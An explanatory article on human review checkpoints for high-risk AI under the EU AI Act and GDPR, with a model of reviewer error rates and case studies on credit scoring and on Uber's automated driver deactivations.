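# Human review checkpoints for sensitive uses of AI under the EU AI Act

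## Review checkpoints and the duties in the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are stricter for systems that pose more risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes light duties or none on most ordinary software. High-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, score borrowers or match faces, fall in between. Companies and public bodies may use these systems only under a list of requirements. One requirement is human oversight, which means that people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system.

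A human review checkpoint is a narrower form of human oversight, a step at which a named person must examine an AI output and can approve, change or reject it. A loan officer who must sign off a computed refusal before the letter goes out works at a checkpoint, and so does a colleague who reopens the case after the applicant complains. An engineer who watches a dashboard and can halt the scoring system also exercises human oversight, but may never review an individual refusal.

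The duties fall on providers and deployers and protect affected persons. In the Act's definitions, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicants are the affected persons.

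### Where the person stands in the process

Organisations place people in AI-assisted processes in five main ways. The last column of the table matters most, because it shows what happens when the reviewer is unavailable.

| Arrangement | What the person examines | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | Each output, before anyone acts on it | The output waits |
| Second reader | The same case that another reader, human or AI, also assesses | The case stays open until both readings are in |
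| Referral of selected cases | Only the outputs that a rule picks out, such as uncertain scores | The referred case waits, and all the others take effect unseen |
| Monitoring with a stop control | The running system, often through totals and alerts | Outputs keep taking effect |
| Review after a complaint | One decision that has already taken effect | The decision stands |

Each arrangement has a weakness. Approval before an output takes effect requires a lot of labour, and a person who approves hundreds of outputs a day may stop reading them. A second reader adds little if they have seen the first reading and drift towards it. Referral saves labour, but nobody looks at the cases that are not selected, so the selection rule determines which errors can be caught. Review after a complaint depends on the affected person knowing there is something to complain about.

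The five arrangements rest on one distinction, between approving each decision and supervising a system that runs by itself. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this as the difference between a gate and a switch. With a gate, the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person. With a switch, the process produces decisions by default, and the person can prevent or change them. The paper illustrates this with a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the human leaves the room, the computer does nothing at level 5 but still carries out its suggestion at level 6.

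Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring, periodic review of logs, and limits that a person sets before the system starts. The timing of supervision also matters, because it determines whether a person can step in before a particular output takes effect. If an office holds back a day's decisions until someone has checked the batch, the reviewer can still correct a wrong decision before it reaches the applicant. A weekly audit of decisions already sent out can improve later decisions, but it doesn't help someone already refused unless the office reopens their file.

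In a non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), tends to prefer human approval before an action to intervention afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when the volume is high. In one of its examples, a smart insulin pump system proposes a dose, and the patient loads the pump only after the doctor has confirmed or adjusted it. In another, a public official checks the amount of aid that a system proposes for each family.

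Baum and Laux are less convinced by gates. A person who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgment is a necessary link in the decision chain but oversees nothing. On their account, oversight under the Act is a supervising role outside that chain, which requires real preparation and a real ability to step in. They think a good switch can protect people better than the mere human presence that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, appears from its wording to require for decisions with serious effects.

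The two positions are compatible, since AESIA is concerned with irreversible harm and Baum and Laux with inattentive reviewers. Requiring a doctor to approve an insulin dose before it is given is the right default. Whether this protects the patient depends on how often the doctor notices a bad dose, which has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the design of the process.

Often the only plausible overseer is the person who already runs the checkpoint. Baum and Laux accept this but treat it as a design problem, because someone who runs a process loses some of the distance needed to judge it. One remedy is to add overseers at other levels. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026) sketch how this could work in hiring, where software transcribes interviews and a second module evaluates the applicants. The main risk is that the transcription makes more errors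 for certain applicants. The recruiter can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently. A second overseer, who watches the whole system, can warn the others and stop the module. Compliance staff can also stop it and propose fixes for the unfairness. These layers make sense because a recruiter cannot tell from one garbled transcript that the errors cluster in one group.

### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

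A system can become high-risk by two routes. The first runs through products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and if that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Medical devices and lifts are typical examples. The second route runs through uses. Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics
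- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed within these areas count. Under the use-based route, whether a system counts depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents.

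The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a company cannot avoid high-risk status by putting a human in the process. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the use appears in Annex III. Human oversight is a requirement for systems classified as high-risk.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. The type and degree of human involvement can therefore help show that a system is exempt. A tool that files incoming applications by document type might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would be much less likely to, and systems that profile people never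 do. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the combination as a whole.

These guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts even in final form. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had not adopted the final version as of 20 November 2026. The Commission has announced separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

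The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Both dates are fixed, and Legal 500 warns companies against counting on another extension if the standards come late. The legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where sector law governs, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules.

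The Act's high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market or in service before they took effect for it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off applies by type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical units under the old terms, as a recital to the Regulation explains. A provider that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new private employers for years without having to design it for human oversight. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

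### What providers must build and explain

The central provision in the European Commission's consolidated text is Article 14. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

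The fourth paragraph is the most concrete. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output";
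- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools and methods exist;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Points (d) and (e) correspond roughly to the two kinds of control. A reviewer at a checkpoint needs (d), because without the power to override an output they can only read it, while a person supervising a running system needs (e) most.

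Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. This is a modest target, because someone can know that people over-trust machines and still do it. AESIA suggests a more demanding measure, a "forced error" mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes in a test environment. In the insulin example, the system proposes a wrong dose from abnormal blood values, and the doctor should flag it and enter the right one. AESIA would have deployers run such tests before release and again in training, but never in live use, where a planted error could hurt someone.

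These four paragraphs do not require a person to look at each output. Article 14(5) is the only provision of the Act that requires case-by-case confirmation. With exceptions, two people must verify a match from remote biometric identification. In all other cases, the provider's measures and the deployer's choices determine whether there is a checkpoint and what kind it is. AESIA divides the work in the same way, with the deployer setting the level of autonomy for its own use and the provider supplying the mechanisms that make that level possible.

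Reviewers also need information about the system they are checking, so Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and clear to the deployer. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could lower it. Where appropriate, they must report performance for particular groups of people and help deployers to interpret the output. They must also describe the oversight measures under Article 14. A deployer should therefore learn roughly how often the system is wrong. The instructions do not have to state how often human reviewers notice these errors, although a deployer would need both figures to judge whether a checkpoint works.

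### What deployers must do

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A review checkpoint can fail any of these requirements. For example, a junior caseworker who understands the system well may lack the authority to depart from its score, and a senior caseworker with that authority may have only two minutes per file.

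Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that even correct use could create a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Logs are useful for checking reviewers if they record both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, as AESIA recommends.

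How far these duties go is open to dispute. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a deployer's obligation to follow instructions does not clearly require it to set up complex oversight mechanisms, and that the monitoring duty amounts to passively observing the system and suspending its use when risks appear. If that reading is right, much depends on how precisely the provider writes the oversight measures. A deployer could comply with an instruction that "a qualified user should check the results" by doing very little, especially because Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

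Article 26(2) requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems have the competence and support their task needs. The July 2026 amendments left this requirement unchanged but softened a related rule in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now support AI literacy among their staff in general, but need not guarantee any specific level of it.

The Act also contains duties to inform, which matter for checkpoints because an affected person who does not know about the system is unlikely to ask anyone to review its output:

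- Affected persons: deployers of Annex III systems that make or help to make decisions about people must tell them so (Article 26(11)).
- Affected persons who ask: deployers must explain the system's role in certain decisions with serious effects (Article 86).
- Workers: employers must inform workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at the workplace (Article 26(7)).
- The public: providers and deployers must disclose certain AI interactions and AI-made content, with an exemption for some human-reviewed text (Article 50).

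The duties in Article 26 will apply from the dates set for high-risk systems. Those in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, except that older generative systems have a short transition period for marking their output.

### When review removes errors and when it adds them

None of these provisions sets a minimum for how well reviewers must perform. This matters because adding a person can make results worse, as simple arithmetic shows.

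Take a system that gives yes-or-no answers, so that a reviewer who changes an answer turns a wrong one into a right one or the reverse. Four numbers describe the checkpoint:

- *e* is the error share, the proportion of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- *r* is the reviewed share, the proportion of outputs that a person looks at.
- *d* is the catch rate, the proportion of wrong outputs in front of the reviewer that the reviewer corrects.
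- *w* is the wrongful-override rate, the proportion of correct outputs in front of the reviewer that the reviewer overturns.

Suppose that chance decides which cases go to review. Of the wrong outputs, a share *rd* gets corrected, which leaves *e*(1 − *rd*). Of the correct outputs, which make up 1 − *e* of the total, reviewers spoil a share *rw*. Adding the two gives the share of cases that end up wrong:

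remaining error = *e*(1 − *rd*) + (1 − *e*)*rw*

In an invented example, a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A person reviews all 1,000, corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct answers. This leaves 60 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 105, compared with 100 without review.

A wrongful-override rate of 5% sounds low, and it does the damage because there are nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones for it to act on. Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, that is, if *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. Rearranged, the condition is:

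*d*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. In the example it is 40/5, or 8, and the right side is 90/10, or 9, so the reviewer falls just short. The condition does not depend on the reviewed share *r*, so reviewing only half of the cases would halve the number of added errors, for an average of 102.5 errors in total, but review would still do more harm than good.

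The right side grows quickly as the system improves. The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the accuracy of the system.

| Error share of the system | Errors in 1,000 cases without review | Errors after this reviewer checks all cases | *d*/*w* needed for review to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | above 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 105 | above 9 |
| 5% | 50 | about 78 | above 19 |
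| 1% | 10 | about 56 | above 99 |

A more accurate system needs a more discerning reviewer. The same reviewer who cuts a mediocre system's errors by a fifth can multiply a very good system's errors more than fivefold by overturning correct answers. If 1% of a system's answers are wrong, even a reviewer who catches every mistake reduces the total number of errors only by overturning less than about 1% of the correct answers.

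The same reviewer can reduce errors when a rule refers only some cases for review, because the referred cases can contain a higher share of errors. Suppose a rule refers 200 of the 1,000 cases, including 60 of the 100 errors. The error share among the referred cases is 30%, and the ratio needed drops to about 2.3. The reviewer corrects 24 errors and spoils 7 of the 140 correct answers, which leaves 83 errors across all 1,000 cases for a fifth of the work of reviewing every case. This result depends on how well the rule finds the doubtful cases. When a rule selects the cases, the formula holds only for those cases and must use their error share.

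In these terms, automation bias appears as a low catch rate, usually with a low wrongful-override rate. If a reviewer approves everything, *d* and *w* are both zero and the remaining error is exactly *e*. The process still requires the checkpoint, but the results are the same as if there were no reviewer.

The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly, is the easiest figure for an organisation to get from its logs, but it is a poor guide to the quality of review. In the first example, the reviewer changes 85 of 1,000 answers, or 8.5%, which may look like healthy independence, but more than half of those changes are mistakes. Another reviewer with the same rate could have corrected 85 real errors and missed only 15. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing the right answers, which are available in a test with planted errors but often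 not in live cases.

The formula also treats every error as equally bad, but in many uses some errors are worse than others. If the 40 corrected cases are families whom the system wrongly refused aid, and the 45 new errors are families who now receive aid by mistake, an office could reasonably prefer 105 errors to 100. The office should make that choice knowingly and give each kind of error its own weight.

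*d* and *w* also change as the system improves. Baum and Laux recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the "ironies of automation", that automating a task leaves people with a harder remaining job and less practice at it. If that holds at a checkpoint, the catch rate may fall as errors become rarer, while the ratio the reviewer has to beat rises.

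## Credit scores and the question of who decided

A reviewer can only check a decision if it is clear which step is the decision. In consumer credit, companies have disputed which step that is. A credit bureau collects data on how people pay their bills and turns it into a score. A bank, phone company or energy supplier buys the score and accepts or refuses the applicant. As long as each company can say the other decides, neither has much reason to employ a reviewer.

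### A refused loan and Article 22

SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

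After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it can.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

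- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This intervention is a safeguard for a decision that a machine has already made. If a person really takes part before the decision, it is not solely automated and the Article 22 prohibition does not apply.

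The CJEU found that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is a decision. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bureau would owe them none if it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the score was calculated.

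This test depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score. The lender's own step need not be automated, so Article 22 still applies to the bureau if a clerk signs a refusal whenever the score is low.

SCHUFA welcomed the ruling. According to teltarif's report *Schufa-Score darf nicht maßgeblich für Kreditwürdigkeit sein (Update)*, it said its customers mostly reported that scores were important but not usually decisive on their own. That is compatible with the finding from Wiesbaden, because a bank may weigh many factors when the score is good and still refuse nearly everyone whose score is bad.

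### One application and three places for a reviewer

A case that Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided on 25 September 2025 shows the steps from credit score to refusal. In October 2023 an agent applied for an energy contract on a consumer's behalf. The supplier's system automatically asked the credit bureau KSV1870 for a "RiskIndicator", a number that rises with the risk of payment problems. According to the complaint, the consumer's was 403. A later letter from the supplier suggests that it automatically refused anyone at 400 or above. The consumer received a welcome email and, within the same minute, a refusal on credit grounds. The authority concluded that no person could have checked the file, decided and written the message in that time.

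A reviewer at the credit bureau could see the entries behind the score, correct a wrong one and have the score recalculated. KSV1870 did this after a consumer complained, and the manual recheck produced a better score. But a bureau's reviewer cannot reverse a refusal and knows little about the application. SCHUFA, for example, has no information on people's income.

It is also hard to say what counts as an error. A score is a probability, so one paid or unpaid bill cannot prove it wrong, and a catch rate at this point can only measure mistakes in the data or the calculation. Volume is another obstacle, since SCHUFA issued an average of 320,000 reports a day in 2023, and reviewing each for one minute would take about 670 people working eight hours. A bureau could more realistically refer only doubtful files, such as those with contradictory entries, to a person.

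A reviewer at the lender or supplier has the application and can ask for further documents, accept the applicant or offer other terms. But the reviewer usually lacks the reason for the score. Someone who sees only "403" can depart from it but has little basis for knowing when to do so.

The Datenschutzbehörde did not require a human review checkpoint at this stage. The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. At 30 minutes each, checking even 6,000 manually would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees. The authority found this economically unreasonable, so it accepted the automated refusal as necessary for the contract.

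The estimate assumes a review of every application, but applicants the supplier accepts do not need one. If the supplier refused one applicant in ten (an invented rate, for illustration), checking only the refusals would take 300 hours, which is less than the work of two full-time employees. Checking only scores just over the cut-off would take even less time. The workload argument is much weaker against a checkpoint limited in either way.

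Inexpensive human review can still add more errors than it corrects. Banks and online retailers estimate that about 6% of credit refusals are unjustified, Roggemann and Damar-Blanken reported for a Hamburg research institute in *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024). If that figure held at a given lender, a reviewer of refusals would have to be about 16 times as likely to overturn an unjustified refusal as a justified one (94/6) before the total number of errors fell. The estimate comes from the companies that refuse the credit, so it may be too low, in which case the required ratio would be lower too. Applicants and lenders will also weigh wrong refusals and bad loans differently.

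A reviewer who steps in after a complaint can potentially see the most, because the applicant can supply documents and point out mistakes, but the review may come too late. The supplier reconsidered and offered the consumer a less favourable tariff in January 2024, about twelve weeks after the refusal. By then the consumer had signed a worse contract with a competitor. The bureau's recheck came later still and could only help with future applications.

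The consumer argued that a right to human intervention comes too late if it starts only after a refusal. The authority disagreed, because hardly anyone would ask for a review of a decision in their favour. That explains why the right to complain starts after a refusal, but it doesn't count against a supplier holding back refusals until someone has checked them, which would need no request from the applicant.

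KSV1870 had breached Article 22 because it had no contract with the consumer, no consent and no law that authorised its automated decision, but the supplier could rely on the contract exception. This is awkward because the supplier's lawful refusal rested on a score that KSV1870 had unlawfully produced for that purpose. The decision was not final when noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the consumer, published it, and the group expected both companies to appeal.

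### What the applicant must be told

People need to know what went wrong to complain effectively, so Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles those subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Yet the information the bureau gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

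A court-appointed expert thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals that the bureau used. The CJEU instead required the company to explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. It could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, an applicant with a score of 403 might learn that one fewer unpaid bill would have brought it below 400. The applicant could then check the record of unpaid bills and give the reviewer a specific point to decide.

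Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. A national law cannot deny access as a general rule whenever a business secret is involved, as an Austrian provision had done.

The Datenschutzbehörde applied this standard to KSV1870, which had told the consumer that its variables could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this explanation trivial, because no other effect is conceivable. It gave the bureau and the supplier four weeks to explain which data went into the score and how each item influenced it. The supplier had to do so even though its automated refusal was lawful.

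OQ's case returned to the court in Wiesbaden. On 19 November 2025, seven years after her complaint, the court held that SCHUFA had to explain individually which factors and weights produced her score of 85.96%, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports.

Regulators have also imposed fines. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. The company's system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. It accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because it cooperated. In 2023, Berlin's commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over an unexplained card refusal, according to the press release *Computer sagt Nein* (2023). Both fines were for poor explanation,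 so a company could avoid such a fine by explaining a refusal well, even if the refusal was a bad one.

### When the right to an explanation begins

Courts have disagreed about who can demand an explanation. In April 2025 the regional court LG München II (2025) held that a credit bureau does not have to give one if there is no decision under Article 22 GDPR, and that it can invoke its trade secrets. In the same month LG Bayreuth (2025) ordered a bureau to explain inputs and weights, and did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold them.

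The highest courts have since held that the right depends on an actual decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered a case in which a mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score in 2019. The lower court had thought it sufficient that such a score could determine how the company treats a customer. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026 because nobody had established that the score had led to a particular decision about this customer.

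Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, but made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Applicants need only show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision soon followed, according to *Schufa-Urteil* in the Berliner Zeitung. Courts then presume that the score was decisive, although SCHUFA can rebut this, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*. The Federal Court sent the cases back to the appeal court in Dresden, which had not examined whether the scores had influenced any contract.

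The presumption solves a problem for rejected applicants, who cannot look into a bank's files. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary in Netzpolitik, objects that people can now examine the method only after it has harmed them. The objection is fair about the weights, but people can still ask for their stored data at any time and find a wrong entry before a lender sees it.

### What remains when a person takes part

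The AI Act's duties to notify and to explain depend on what the system is used for. Annex III covers AI used to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except AI used to detect financial fraud. The notice duty in Article 26(11), as published by the European Commission, will therefore apply to credit scoring even where a person makes the final decision. The table lists this duty and the Article 86 duty to explain alongside the two GDPR rights.

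| Right | What triggers it | What the applicant receives | If a person takes part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention, GDPR Article 22(3) | A solely automated decision with serious effects, under the contract or consent exception | A review by a person and a chance to object | Falls away if the person really decides and no score determines the result |
| Explanation of the logic, GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with serious effects, and a request | The procedure and principles applied to the applicant's data | Falls away if the person really decides and no score determines the result |
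| Notice, AI Act Article 26(11) | Use of an Annex III system to make or help make a decision about someone | The fact that the deployer uses the system | Stays |
| Explanation, AI Act Article 86 | A deployer's decision, based on the system's output, with serious effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Stays, as long as the decision is based on the output |

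If a bank clerk weighs a credit score against an applicant's income and job history and then refuses the loan, the applicant may lose the right to an explanation under the GDPR but keeps both rights under the AI Act. The explanation under Article 86 is less detailed, because it must cover the system's role in the decision but need not explain how the system calculated the score from the applicant's data.

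Article 86 could also reopen the gap that the CJEU closed in the SCHUFA case. It binds a deployer that takes a decision. If a bureau runs the AI system and a bank only buys the resulting score, the bank may not count as a deployer, and the bureau may again argue that it made no decision. It is unclear whether courts will apply the SCHUFA reasoning to the AI Act.

### A signature or a real reviewer

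These triggers give companies a reason to add a person for appearance's sake. If a clerk's approval means a refusal is not solely automated, the lender avoids the prohibition and the duties to offer human intervention and explain the logic, each of which would cost far more than the approval. Lenders may even benefit from waiting a few days without reconsidering the case, because the German presumption depends on the refusal closely following the score.

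The SCHUFA ruling weakens the incentive to add a token human reviewer, because the credit bureau's scoring still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender's clerk follows the score. It deters lenders less, since their own duties still depend on whether the clerk had a real part in the decision. Dutch courts have had to decide whether human involvement was real in cases about ride-hailing platforms.

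Article 14 of the AI Act removes part of the incentive to add a nominal human signature, because its duties apply to a high-risk system whether or not someone signs each decision. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as also requiring more than a person's presence, so a clerk without the reasons for a score or the time to question it would fall short. But Article 14 doesn't give a refused applicant the right to have a person look at their case. The GDPR gives individuals a stronger right, although its standard for human involvement is weaker.

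A lender that says its staff make the decisions should have to show this from its records. The useful figure is how often staff accept applicants whose scores fall below the cut-off for a good risk. A rate near zero is strong evidence that the score determines the outcome.

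## Ride-hailing drivers removed by software

In April 2023 Uber failed to convince the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had made the decisions to permanently deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The deactivations ended the drivers' work through the ride-hailing app. Uber said that employees had investigated each case, but the court found that this human involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

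### What the reviewers in Kraków did

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, brought the appeal for three drivers in the UK and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The court ruled the same day in two related cases, in which drivers sought information from Uber and from its competitor Ola.

Uber's software searched trip data for signs of fraud. One rule compared the number of cancelled trips that had paid a driver a cancellation fee with the number of trips the driver had completed. Too many fees in a short period triggered a fraud signal.

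According to Uber, its Risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated the signal manually. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes two reviewers who followed internal protocols. Uber told the drivers that they had committed fraud and that the decision was final. Nobody from the company had spoken to them, according to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

A lower court accepted in 2021 that people were sufficiently involved, but the appeal court overturned that finding, as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court notes. The EU's data protection authorities had already said in guidelines that human involvement must be more than symbolic and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) summarises in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

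Uber's evidence did not meet this test. It did not establish that the reviewers had the expertise to judge a fraud signal. It also included no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

Contact with the driver matters because the same trip data can result from either fraud or bad luck. A driver with many cancellation fees may be cheating, or may be waiting outside a stadium where passengers keep switching to closer cars. A reviewer who sees only the counts that triggered the signal has little basis for disagreeing with it.

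The ruling depended on whether Uber could show that its reviewers had thought about the cases, and the court did not need to establish that they hadn't. A company in this position should therefore record what the reviewer looked at, what the driver said, and how often reviewers restored an account. This override rate alone is not enough to judge the quality of the reviews.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has since proposed a similar standard. In a draft published for consultation in March 2025, it argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land.

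### What the drivers could find out

The court treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions, so the drivers could demand an explanation of the logic under the GDPR. It granted most of the requests in the three cases but refused one driver's. Companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola invoked trade secrets, but the court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

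Uber responded by describing its human review again. According to ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case, Uber gave no information about the profiling or the factors that led to the dismissals. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply. The court found the explanation for another driver sufficient for the time being, because Uber had set out in a few sentences a simple rule about cancellation fees and why that driver's trips had triggered it.

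Metikoš criticises the appeal court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, since software can also play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. Under this limit, drivers must show that the human reviewer had little influence on the decision before they can learn how the software assessed them, but the company holds most of the evidence about the reviewer.

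### Fines for removals with no reviewer

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions made without human involvement. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, the AP objected to Uber automatically deactivating drivers, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

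Uber has appealed the decision. According to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. The AP says Uber has since stopped the conduct.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian food delivery company, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024. In the 2021 case, Foodinho's system rated its couriers and gave those with low ratings fewer chances to work. The Garante found that the company had not given couriers a proper way to reach a human or contest the results.

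### The case for acting first

Platforms have two main arguments for letting software act without human review. One is speed, because a driver who fakes trips can continue until someone steps in. The other is scale, because a large platform has too many suspicious trips for people to examine each one.

Uber's figures weaken the argument that there are too many cases for people to review, at least for permanent removals. The company said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Reviewing all of those cases would have taken 63 hours at 30 minutes each, the time the Austrian authority assumed for checking an energy contract. Fraud suspensions are probably far more numerous, but the AP has not published a count.

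Speed is the better argument for letting software remove drivers without human review. The usual reply is that software can suspend an account temporarily while a person reviews the case, which stops the fraud without making the software's judgment final. Whether this is fair depends on how often the fraud signals are correct. In a hypothetical case, a cheating driver would collect €100 in false fees before a reviewer arrives in the morning, and an honest driver would earn €150 in the same hours. Immediately suspending every flagged driver would then save more than it costs only if more than 60% of the signals are correct.

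A platform could also withhold the disputed fees and leave the account open. A driver who was cheating would then gain nothing overnight, and an honest driver would only wait longer for part of their pay. Withholding fees would not be enough when a passenger accuses a driver of assault, but such reports are rarer and more urgent, so the platform could have someone on call to decide those cases.

The AP counted even temporary fraud suspensions among the unlawful automated decisions. A suspension immediately stops the driver's income from the app. The AP's deputy chair said that a human should have looked at these cases first.

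### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted a stricter rule for this kind of work in October 2024. Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, covers work that people find through digital platforms, including delivery, cleaning and translation. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Software may flag a problem, but it may not suspend an account, even temporarily.

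Other duties concern the people who supervise the software:

- Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems regularly, at least every two years, and involve workers' representatives.
- They must employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions.
- They may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these overseers for doing their job.

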